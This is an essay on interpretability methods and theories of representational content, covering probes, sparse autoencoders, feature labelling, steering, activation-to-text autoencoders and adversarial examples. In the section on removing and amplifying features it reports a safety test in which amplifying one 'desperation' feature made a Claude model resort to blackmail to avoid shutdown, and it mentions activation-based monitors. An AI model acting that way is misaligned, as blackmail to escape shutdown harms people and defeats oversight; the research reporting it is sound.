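A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of an input from a network's activations. The programs that read the board from Othello-GPT's activations were probes. Goldstein and Levinstein connect probing with informational theories of content, since a probe that does better than chance shows that the activations share information with the property. Probing therefore has the same problems as those theories. Probes for "yellow butterfly" and "yellow fluttering thing" could both do well on the same activations, and the one for the wider property would often be more accurate.

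The result also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a probe for butterflies reports whether the butterfly feature fires. On the 10,000 training photographs it misclassifies 30 leaves, so it is right 99.7 per cent of the time. If the city set also has 10,000 photographs, with 50 butterflies and 950 scraps of paper that set off the feature, the probe is right 90.5 per cent of the time. A program that always answered "no butterfly" would be right 99.5 per cent of the time on the city set.

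Researchers usually keep probes linear, which means that the probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. As Baker and colleagues explain, the signals leaving the eye already contain the information that identifies an object, but no linear probe could read it, and the brain has to process the signals further before it can use that information. A linear probe therefore tests whether information is present and in a usable format, but not whether anything uses it. For example, a rat's brain might carry easily readable details about the texture of a maze's walls that make no difference to where the rat goes.

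Someone who trains a probe has to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds features without such a list. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. If **x** is the list of activations, the autoencoder looks for directions **d**₁, **d**₂, ... and strengths *f*₁, *f*₂, ..., none of them negative, that keep

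‖**x** − (*f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + ...)‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + ...)

as small as possible. The first part is the error in rebuilding **x**, and λ is a penalty that the researchers set for using features.

For example, suppose three neurons have activations of 2, 0 and 1, and one feature's direction is (0.8, 0, 0.6). A strength of 2.2 in that direction gives (1.76, 0, 1.32), which leaves a squared error of 0.16. Adding a second feature with direction (0.6, 0, −0.8) and strength 0.4 removes the error entirely. The total to minimize is the squared error plus λ times the sum of the strengths. When λ is 0.1, this total is 0.16 + 0.22 = 0.38 with one feature and 0.26 with two, so two are better, but when λ is 1, one is better because the totals are 2.36 and 2.6.

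The number of features a network appears to have therefore depends partly on researchers' choices. When more features are available, one feature may split into several narrower ones. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to decide which version is right. They suggest that there may be no single correct way to divide a network, and that different divisions suit different purposes.

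Sparse autoencoders raise an extra difficulty for theories based on selection, because their features result from two rounds of training. The first trained the network to label photographs or predict text, and the second trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the network's activations from a few features at a time. If a direction helps reconstruct activations but no later layer of the original network relies on it, then only the autoencoder's training selected it, and selected it for reconstruction.

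### Two butterfly features

An autoencoder may find more than a hundred thousand features in one layer, so researchers have language models write the labels. Typically, a language model receives the passages that activate a feature most, along with each token's activation, and writes a short description of what the passages share. The website Neuronpedia publishes these labels for features in many models, including one for a clear butterfly feature in Google's Gemma 2.

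Two language models labelled the Gemma feature. GPT-4o mini described it as references to butterflies or butterfly-related themes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite described it as "butterfly and butterflies". The feature is active on 0.008 per cent of tokens, or about 250 in a sample of 3.1 million. Neuronpedia also lists the output tokens that the feature would directly make more probable if no later layer intervened. "Butterfly" and "butterflies", with and without capitals, are at the top, followed by the Chinese, Spanish and Portuguese words for butterfly. The strongest of these effects is 2.17, compared with −0.48 for the strongest effect in the opposite direction.

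The evidence from inputs and outputs agrees here, and the foreign words suggest that the feature isn't just responding to an English spelling. The agreement between the two labels is weaker evidence than it seems, because both come from much the same passages. It also doesn't show whether the feature stands for the insect or for any use of the word. Testing passages about a swimmer's butterfly stroke and about a monarch on a milkweed plant would help distinguish the two.

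A feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 is harder to interpret. One of its automatic labels on Neuronpedia is "descriptive attributes of moths and butterflies", and another refers to descriptions of an organism's coloration. Its top output tokens include "Garcia", "Thomas", "Insert" and the German word "daß", which fit neither label. Its strongest positive effect on a token is 0.08 and its strongest negative effect is −0.07, so the list may be little more than noise. If the feature affects the model's output, it probably does so through later layers.

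Encyclopedia articles about obscure moths often contain little besides the wingspan and wing colours. If passages like these activate the feature most, both labels describe them well. A researcher could distinguish between the labels by writing passages that mention moths without colours and colours without moths, much as Ewert separated shape from direction of motion in his toad experiments.

| Passage | Prediction from "moths and butterflies" | Prediction from "an organism's coloration" |
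|---|---|---|
| The brown and white forewings of a moth | Active | Active |
| A butterfly's wingspan and the plants its caterpillars eat, with no colours | Active | Silent |
| The green and red plumage of a parrot | Silent | Active |
| How to repair a bicycle | Silent | Silent |

If the feature responds only to the first passage, neither label is right, and "colours of moths and butterflies" would be better. If it responds to the first three, it may stand for descriptions of living things in general. Researchers could then remove the feature while the model reads about the parrot and about the caterpillars, and see which predictions get worse.

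Even the complete results would show only what the feature responds to now and what effects it has. Suppose it responds to parrots at half strength. Training may have favoured that response because it improved the model's predictions about birds, or the response may be a side effect of the feature's response to moths, and training never had much reason to remove it. A researcher would need the training text to find out which, but Meta has released Llama 3.1's weights and not the text.

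### How well labels predict activations

A label is a hypothesis about what will activate a feature, so researchers can test it on new text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tested a Claude 3 Sonnet feature that they identified with the Golden Gate Bridge. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, read passages that activated the feature to different degrees and rate from 0 to 3 how well each fitted that interpretation. Passages that activated the feature strongly were nearly all about the bridge. Some that activated it more weakly were about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

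This tests specificity, which is how often the bridge is the topic when the feature is active. Sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the bridge is the topic. It is harder to measure because it requires a separate search for texts about the bridge. In the meadow, the detector's specificity was 97 per cent, the share of its firings that were at butterflies, and its sensitivity was 100 per cent, since it missed none.

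More recent tests cover whole populations of features, though the best ones concern neurons and not the features that autoencoders find. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. They then tested the descriptions in three ways:

1. A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time.
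2. A model used the description to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers switched the neuron off and put the predicted activations in its place, they repaired 73 per cent of the damage that it was possible to repair.
3. A model used the description to write new passages, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

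These results are far better than any from a few years earlier. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in 2023, by its most generous measure. He now estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He warns that the figure depends on what one counts as a single thing and how far one looks into weak activations. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to sea voyages and steam engines.

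The 95 per cent result would not help much in choosing between the two labels for the Llama feature. Suppose the feature is active on 100 passages about the colours of moths, and a judge has to separate them from 100 random passages. Hardly any random passage is about moths or the colour of an animal, so the judge could get every answer right with either label. Only near misses, such as the parrot and the caterpillars, distinguish the labels. The simulation test is stricter because it requires a prediction of the activation strength at each token and checks whether the predicted values can replace the neuron's real ones.

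Researchers can extend the causal profile beyond any existing collection of text by writing new passages, which partly addresses the worry that Bolukbasi and colleagues raised. But the text that activates a neuron most may be quite unlike the text that shaped it, just as the animal's detector might respond most strongly to a paper butterfly twice the normal size and brighter than any real one.

Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong activations because weak ones seem to matter little. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of certain activations to zero for each token, the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objects that this figure comes from one model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in error and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In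 the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, still much more than the 7.8 per cent that Tigges and colleagues kept. The number of neurons needed for each token nevertheless grew about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest. Ignoring weak activations is therefore safer in some networks than in others.

Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), notes that interpretability was supposed to help people predict what models will do in situations nobody has tried. Accuracy on text from a familiar dataset is weak evidence that it can do this.

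### Removing and amplifying features

A feature can carry information that the model doesn't use, so researchers also change the feature's value and see how the output changes. They can set it to zero or fix it at a high value, which they call steering. Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal activation and asked Claude what its physical form was, and Claude answered that it was the bridge.

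That shows that later layers treat the feature as related to the bridge. But setting a feature to ten times its normal maximum is a bit like stimulating the animal's detector with an electrode. It shows what the connections can do, not what they ordinarily do. Switching off a feature that is already active is closer to ordinary use.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, used this approach on two features in an Anthropic model that both seem to stand for green. Their strongest triggers look alike, and both make words for green more probable. Both are also active when someone asks the model what colour grass is, but suppressing the first changes the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second leaves it unchanged. This is because the second feature feeds mainly into features in later layers for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. When the question was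 about the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

These two features are a problem for any theory in which content depends only on causes. Such a theory implies that if nearly the same things activate them, they should mean nearly the same thing. Under a theory based on the consumer, one can be for naming the colour and the other for writing its code.

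To test whether labels predict such effects, Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the answer to a certain question. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

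| What Claude could see about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Strongest triggers | 0.457 |
| Strongest triggers and top output tokens | 0.446 |
| Strongest triggers and connected later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

When given only the strongest triggers, Claude did little better than chance. The test is small, and the researchers chose groups of similar-looking features, so labels probably predict effects better for most features. But these are the cases where someone would need an accurate label. In a safety test, for example, several features seemed to stand for desperation, but only one, when amplified, made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown.

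Looking at outputs can also make a disjointed feature look unified. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the token "John" more probable (the tool is called John the Ripper). Its triggers alone would suggest that it means "password cracker or evangelist", and its automatic label, which is based on those triggers, doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer.

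The neuron's firing may be more like an instruction to say "John" than a report that someone called John is the topic. Millikan thinks that simple states often do both, so that the butterfly detector's firing means both "there is food here" and "lunge". If that is right, a label based only on triggers or only on outputs describes just half of the content. Researchers increasingly use both. Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by triggers and outputs together in a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

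### Harding's three criteria

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a standard that combines several of these methods. Her question was when a probe has found a representation of some linguistic property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) and *Representation in large language models* (2025) both discuss her answer, which has three parts:

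1. Information: the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform a particular task.
3. Misrepresentation: the pattern could, in principle, misrepresent the property.

When a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet", a probe that correctly reads "plural" from its activations is evidence that they contain information about the subject's number. If a researcher changes the activations so that the probe reads "singular", and the model then continues with "is" instead of "are", the model was using that information. The change also produces something that looks like an error, because the model behaves as it should if the subject were singular.

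The butterfly feature can satisfy all three criteria. It carries information about butterflies, the network uses it to choose a label, and when it fires at paper, the network wrongly answers "butterfly". Harding's criteria give a reason to call the firing itself false, because its falsity explains why the network fails at the task. To that extent, they account for error, which causal theories could not do, and they do so without appealing to history.

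They rely on a task, though, and someone has to say what the task is. As on Egan's view, the same firing can be an error in one task but not in another. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about what a state represents less general, and so less useful for explaining what a model does across many tasks. That is a real drawback, but some dependence on a task seems right when two outputs use the same feature, such as one for butterflies and one for litter. We could use selection to define the task as whatever training rewarded.

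*Representation in large language models* also drops the third criterion, the possibility of error. Harding, like Shea, wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but the paper argues that neither explains anything alone, so a test for whether a state is a representation needn't require that the state can be wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* considers the criterion redundant because its own requirements for beliefs already include accuracy and use. Someone who only wants to find the states that drive a model's behaviour can perhaps do without the criterion, but dropping it brings back the disjunction problem.

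Harding's criteria also raise a problem for one test of whether a network uses a property. Researchers find the direction from which a linear probe reads the property, erase that direction, and repeat until no linear probe can find the property. If the network then does worse, it seems to have been using the property. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that researchers can't use this procedure to distinguish the property they have in mind from another that occurs with it. For example, erasing "butterfly" from a network that has only seen yellow butterflies may also erase "yellow flutter".

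Williams and colleagues use her work to argue that interpretability needs a theory of content, because researchers who say what a feature represents are relying on some theory whether or not they have chosen one. They consider the objection that philosophy has not yet proved useful here, and answer it with examples. Two philosophers, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, showed that probes meant to find what a language model believes often failed on new kinds of sentences, and argued that the model must also use an internal state for it to count as a belief. Later researchers built new datasets and added interventions in response. This shows that philosophical criticism can improve experiments, but not that researchers must first agree on one theory. The "green" experiments made good progress without one.

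### Putting activations into words

By late 2026, some researchers had begun to translate a network's whole state into sentences without first dividing it into features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a list of the original model's activations in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training adjusts both copies to bring the rebuilt activations closer to the originals. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

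This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The rebuilt activations got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

Many details in the descriptions are still false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more often right, and so are claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the false details as inventions of the describing model. But the description could also be accurate, if the original model wrongly represented the text as being about that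 chronicle. Comparing the description with the text can't show whether the error is in the description or in the original model's internal state.

Editing a description of a model's internal state can help test whether the description is right. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its state mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. About half the time, the model then wrote a mouse rhyme or something similar. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model more likely to give an odd number. These results are good evidence that the descriptions capture something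 the model uses, but they don't show that every sentence in them is right.

A related tool, the Jacobian lens, reads a middle layer by estimating how small changes there would affect later output, so it is closer to a theory of meaning based on use. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards uses in safety. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic now runs monitors on its models based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

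Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced one of their cases back to training. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations referred to that language well before the answer began, as if the model took the user to be a native speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. If those examples shaped the internal state behind the descriptions, that state occurred during training when the question really had come from a Russian speaker, and it helped the model produce the answer that training rewarded. The same state can count as false under a theory based on selection when the user has only ever spoken English, even though the network is working as training shaped it to.

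## Is an odd activation an error or part of what the feature means?

Some programs generate images by gradually removing noise from a picture. In their dialogue for interpretability researchers, Wentworth and Petersen imagine giving one of these programs a noisy picture of a cow at night. The feature that usually responds to horses becomes active, and the program turns the picture into a horse. One could say that the feature means "horse" and its activation was an error, or that it means "horse or cow at night" and its activation was correct.

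Methods that look for a perfect match between features and labels favour treating odd activations as part of what a feature means. Suppose a feature is active on 950 of 1,000 pictures of horses and on all 40 pictures of cows at night. The 50 horse pictures it misses are the ones that show a horse from behind. The label "horse" is then wrong about 90 pictures, while "horse not seen from behind, or cow at night" is wrong about none. A researcher who wants a feature that is active if and only if there is a horse will therefore conclude that this one is polysemantic. Wentworth and Petersen point out that a feature that means only "horse" would look the same if the network sometimes mistook other things for horses.

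They suggest asking what training optimised the feature for. If it has its present weights because it was active on horses, it means "horse", even if training did an imperfect job. (Wentworth isn't sure that this is the right approach.)

One reply to the dialogue objects that if there were no cows at night in the past, nothing selected against responding to them. That is true, but the proposal doesn't require such selection. Horses can explain why the network has the feature even if it was never penalized for responding to a cow, and a toad can be wrong about cardboard without malfunctioning.

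Another reply is that training may not optimise single features at all. A network could recognise everything perfectly with features like "horse or cow at night or submarine" if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. The imaginary unit that fires at both butterflies and school buses is such a feature. Training favoured both of its responses, so neither is a mistake. A researcher therefore can't assume that every odd activation is an error.

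### What the network predicts next

A rival proposal from the replies does not appeal to training. It counts the response to the cow as an error if the network then predicts something only a horse would show. Suppose a network predicts how videos continue, and someone in a video is about to shine a torch on a dark shape. If the network gives brown fur and black-and-white patches equal chances, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe its state. If it confidently predicts a horse and the torch reveals a cow, it was wrong, and anyone can check this.

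This test often agrees with the training history. Suppose that in training the feature was active on 90 horses and 10 cows in the dark. A network that predicts "horse" with a probability of 0.9 and "cow" with 0.1 has an average error of

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33,

while one that gives "horse" a probability of 0.99 and "cow" 0.01 has an average error of 0.47. Training therefore favours the cautious prediction, and both proposals suggest a mixed meaning. If the training videos contained only horses, the confident network would have the lower error, 0.01 against 0.11. It would then be wrong about the first cow it met, and both proposals would count that as an error.

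The prediction test and selection theories give different results for a network without a training history, such as an exact copy that came together by chance. The copy can wrongly predict a horse, which counts as an error under the prediction test, but selection theories imply that its states have no content. The reply's author sees the prediction test's result as an advantage, because we want to say that someone can mistake a comet for a star even if the difference never mattered to anyone's survival. A defender of selection theories could answer that learning can supply the function in such cases, although that doesn't help with the copy, which never learned anything.

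The test has its own problem, because a prediction must also mean something before it can be false. For a network that predicts video frames, we can compare the predicted frame with the actual next frame. But a classifier outputs only a number for the label "horse", and people gave that label its meaning. The test also gives a surprising result for language models. Petersen notes that a model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting its text very well, so it isn't wrong by its own standard.

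*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends a similar view of error. In its example, a network has to tell whether two shapes are the same. For some pairs of different shapes, an internal state takes the value that normally goes with "same", and the network outputs the wrong label. It is natural to say that this part of the network misrepresents the shapes as the same, since that helps explain the wrong output.

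### Written words in CLIP

CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, has neurons that respond to photographs of something, drawings of it and its written name (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*). OpenAI described one as a finance neuron because it responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". When the researchers put wrong handwritten labels on common objects, CLIP often classified the objects by the label.

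To measure the effect, they added text at the same eight places on each of 1,000 photographs, changing about 7 to 8 per cent of the pixels. Without the text, CLIP had classified 74.2 per cent of the photographs correctly.

| Added text | Class the text was meant to produce | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
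| $$$ | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

On a theory based on selection, CLIP's finance neuron is not wrong when it responds to a dog covered in dollar signs. Pictures with dollar signs in CLIP's training probably had captions about money, so responding to the signs helped to match pictures with captions. On this theory, the neuron therefore means something like "this picture has to do with money", which is true of the picture of the dog. The error comes afterwards, when a probe trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, uses CLIP's activity to name the object and labels the dog a piggy bank. In the ImageNet photographs, the finance neuron was presumably active much more often for piggy banks than for dogs with dollar signs on them.

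Under the prediction test, whether the activation is an error depends on the task. If the task is to match the picture with a caption, "a dog with dollar signs on it" may do well, and the activation need not be an error. If the task is to name the object using the probe, the neuron contributes to a false answer. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a cue that goes with the right answer in training but not elsewhere. Written words are such a shortcut for naming objects, though they are good evidence for matching captions.

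Newer models still make these mistakes. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that written labels lowered accuracy by 26 per cent on average across 99 models that handle images and text, which were tested on a benchmark called SCAM. Researchers have traced the effect in CLIP to certain attention heads, parts of the network that pass information from one region of the image to another. *Dyslexify* (2025) and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describe ways to find the parts that process writing and reduce their influence. If separate parts handle writing and appearance, a neuron that responds to both may combine two earlier states with simpler contents.

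### Patterns people can't see

Another kind of odd activation has no visible cause. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed so slightly that people don't notice, but a network classifies it differently. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these errors are responses to real regularities in the photographs, though many researchers had regarded them as flaws in the networks.

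"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" uses "feature" for a property of the picture, expressed as a function *f* that gives each picture *x* a number. Let *y* be 1 for butterflies and −1 for everything else. The property is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, and robust if that average stays above zero when an adversary changes every picture in the worst permitted way. For example, a faint texture might have a value of 0.3 in butterfly pictures and −0.3 in the others. If the adversary can shift that value by 0.5 in either direction without anyone noticing, the average drops from 0.3 to −0.2, so the texture is useful but not robust.

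To find out whether networks use such properties, Ilyas and colleagues started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each training picture slightly so that a trained network put it in a wrong class, then relabelled the picture as that class. To a person, the new labels looked like mistakes, such as a dog labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment with a selection of classes from ImageNet.

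| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed, with a wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed, with the same wrong class for every picture of one kind | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The last row is the most striking. If all dogs are labelled "cat", a network that learns from their visible shape will call ordinary dogs cats. To do well on ordinary photographs, it has to learn from the invisible changes, and these must contain patterns that ordinary cats also have.

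Critics have found other contributions to the result. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that faint traces of robust properties could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on ordinary photographs. He treats the original experiment as a special case of learning from errors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues tested the usefulness of these patterns only for networks trained on labelled images.

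Some adversarial examples seem to be flaws in one network. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained separately. His changed pictures fooled the first network 98.6 per cent of the time and a newly trained network 0.8 per cent of the time. With the usual method, the figures were 99.6 and 52.1 per cent. When he repeated the training experiment with his pictures, the new network classified 2.5 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7 per cent when the pictures were made with the usual method. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) draws the same distinction and describes "adversarial bugs" as blind spots in one particular set of weights.

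Testing other networks can therefore help explain an odd activation. If networks trained separately on the same data respond in the same way, the data probably contain a pattern that explains it. But this doesn't show that the activation is correct. A cat pattern that people can't see in a picture of a dog is much like yellow flutter without a butterfly. On Neander's theory, the feature may represent the pattern itself, in which case its response to the dog picture is correct. On Millikan's theory, the response is an error, because the pattern helped in training only when the picture showed a cat, or at least had the label "cat". A response caused by a blind spot in a single network is an error on both theories, because training never favoured it.

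### How responses get mixed

A neuron can respond to a mix of things for different reasons, and a list of its triggers may not reveal the reason. Goh and colleagues discuss a neuron in an older image network that responds to cat heads and to cars. They considered whether it was responding to something the two share, such as eyes that look like headlights. To check, they had a program adjust an image until it activated the neuron as strongly as possible. This produced complete cat heads with whiskers and, separately, the metal and corners of cars. They concluded that the neuron responds to two unrelated things.

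Training can favour such a mixture. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical model with a single neuron that either fires or stays silent. There are four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model always gets A right but must otherwise guess among three tokens, so its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The mixed neuron has the lower loss, so on a theory that bases meaning on selection, it means "A or B".

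Other mixtures are side effects. A network often has to keep track of more things than it has neurons. It can do so by giving each thing a direction that overlaps slightly with the others, which researchers call superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, an image network that has to distinguish 1,000 classes using 512 numbers. When a researcher measures one feature's strength, every other active feature adds a little to the result, depending on how much the two directions overlap.

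Suppose each of these overlaps is 0.1 and the butterfly feature fires above 0.5. An ordinary photograph without a butterfly activates two other features at strength 1, which adds up to 0.2, so the butterfly feature does not fire. An unusual picture that activates eight such features gives 0.8, so the butterfly feature fires even though nothing in the picture resembles a butterfly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments, in small models and in ResNet-18, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

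The firing at 0.8 is an error if content depends on selection. Training allowed the directions to overlap because this saved room, not because it was useful for the butterfly feature to respond to those eight things. Finding the same response in many networks would not rule out a side effect, since *Signal in the Noise* (2025) reports that interference between unrelated features carries over from one language model to another.

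Accidents in training can mix responses too. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes networks in which two features share a neuron even though there were enough neurons for both. In CLIP, Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. They suggest that it might be left over from early in training, when the model couldn't yet tell the words apart, but they haven't ruled out coincidence. If the first explanation is right, the mixed response began as a confusion. But if later layers came to use all three responses and training kept them for that reason, the responses are now part of what the neuron means.

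### Features on unusual images

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) tested whether feature labels still fit when images differ from those in training. They trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of an image network and used a model to label each feature from the training images that activated it most. They then took 200 ordinary images, 200 with unfamiliar subjects and 200 in an unfamiliar form, such as blurred photographs or drawings, and used a model to assess whether the labels of the most active features fitted each image. The labels fitted ordinary images better, and the difference was larger in later layers.

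This result could mean that features make more mistakes on unusual images, or that their meanings are wider than their labels, which all came from ordinary images. Some odd activations may also come from the design of these autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active for every image (128 in some layers and 384 in others), even if the image contains nothing that the features stand for.

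An odd activation may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the network it describes. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that training an autoencoder to rebuild activations doesn't guarantee how its features behave on new kinds of data. In one comparison, a classifier using the network's original activations scored 0.998 out of 1 at recognising image classes, while the best combinations of features from two types of autoencoder scored 0.897 and 0.752. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier had more help from labels, but it suggests that a network can contain a distinction that its autoencoder features blur.

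### Testing the butterfly feature on a yellow leaf

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the butterfly feature is wrong when it responds to a yellow leaf. If the feature comes from an autoencoder, the researcher should first check whether the network's original activations distinguish leaves from butterflies, and whether later layers respond to the difference. If both are true, the apparent mistake may be in the autoencoder.

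The next step is to search the training photographs for yellow leaves. Suppose there were 300, all labelled "leaf", and the feature fires at 30 of them. Training then pushed against those firings whenever they made the network more likely to answer "butterfly". If someone had mislabelled most of the 30 as "butterfly", training would have favoured those firings. If there were no yellow leaves, training pushed in neither direction.

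Then the researcher can separate the properties that usually occur together by making images of white butterflies, yellow leaves and leaves cut to the shape of a butterfly, all against the same background. This shows whether colour or shape activates the feature, which is most of what a purely causal theory requires. Neander's theory also requires that training favoured responding to the property, and the example of the two units shows that a preference for colour may instead be left over from the starting weights. Training ten networks from different random weights would help to check this. If only one responds to leaves, its starting weights are the likely cause.

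To trace how the network uses the response, the researcher can switch the feature off while the network looks at the 30 leaves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) expects that changing a feature that stands for a concept will change behaviour connected with that concept. Three results are possible:

1. The probability of "butterfly" falls from 0.60 to 0.05, and that of "leaf" rises. The feature was leading the network to treat the leaf as a butterfly.
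2. The probability of "leaf" falls from 0.90 to 0.50. Later layers were using the feature to recognise leaves.
3. Nothing changes. This doesn't show that the feature has no role, because, as *Representation in large language models* explains, other parts of the network may produce the same result without it.

A classifier's labels provide little evidence for the prediction test. If the network can also fill in missing parts of a picture, the researcher can cover half of the leaf and see whether the network fills in a second wing and antennae.

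Finally, the researcher can add more leaves with correct labels and continue the training. If the response to leaves disappears and the network gets no worse at anything else, the response was probably not useful. If the network gets worse at recognizing leaves until other features take over, the response was useful. One of the replies to Wentworth and Petersen would go further and call a response an error if later selection would remove it. But training could also remove the response to butterflies if someone labelled them all "leaf", and that wouldn't show that the response had been an error. It is safer to use saved versions of the network from the original training to calculate whether each step on the 30 leaves strengthened or weakened the response.

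The table shows how each theory would judge the feature's response to a leaf.

| Result | Causes alone | Neander | Millikan | Prediction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training included leaves labelled "leaf", but the feature still makes the network answer "butterfly" | True | False if training favoured responding to shape as well as colour | False | False |
| Training included no leaves, and the feature makes the network answer "butterfly" | True | Undecided between colour and shape | False | False |
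| Training strengthened the response because it helps the network to recognise leaves | True | True | True | True |
| Switching the feature off changes nothing | True | Undecided without the training history | Undecided | Undecided |

Only the third result leads to the same verdict on every theory. The first comes close, but a causal theorist will still say that the feature means "butterfly or leaf" and that the network makes its mistake later, when it turns that into the answer "butterfly". More experiments on the leaf won't settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree on what the network does.

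The results may also be mixed. Switching the feature off might make the network less likely to call 20 of the leaves butterflies, but worse at recognising the other 10 as leaves. If training strengthened the response because it helped the network recognise those 10, the feature's meaning may include some leaves, and the researcher would have to find out what distinguishes them. If there were no leaves in training, adding some and retraining could produce a feature that clearly responds to shape, but this feature would have a different history and wouldn't show what the old one meant.
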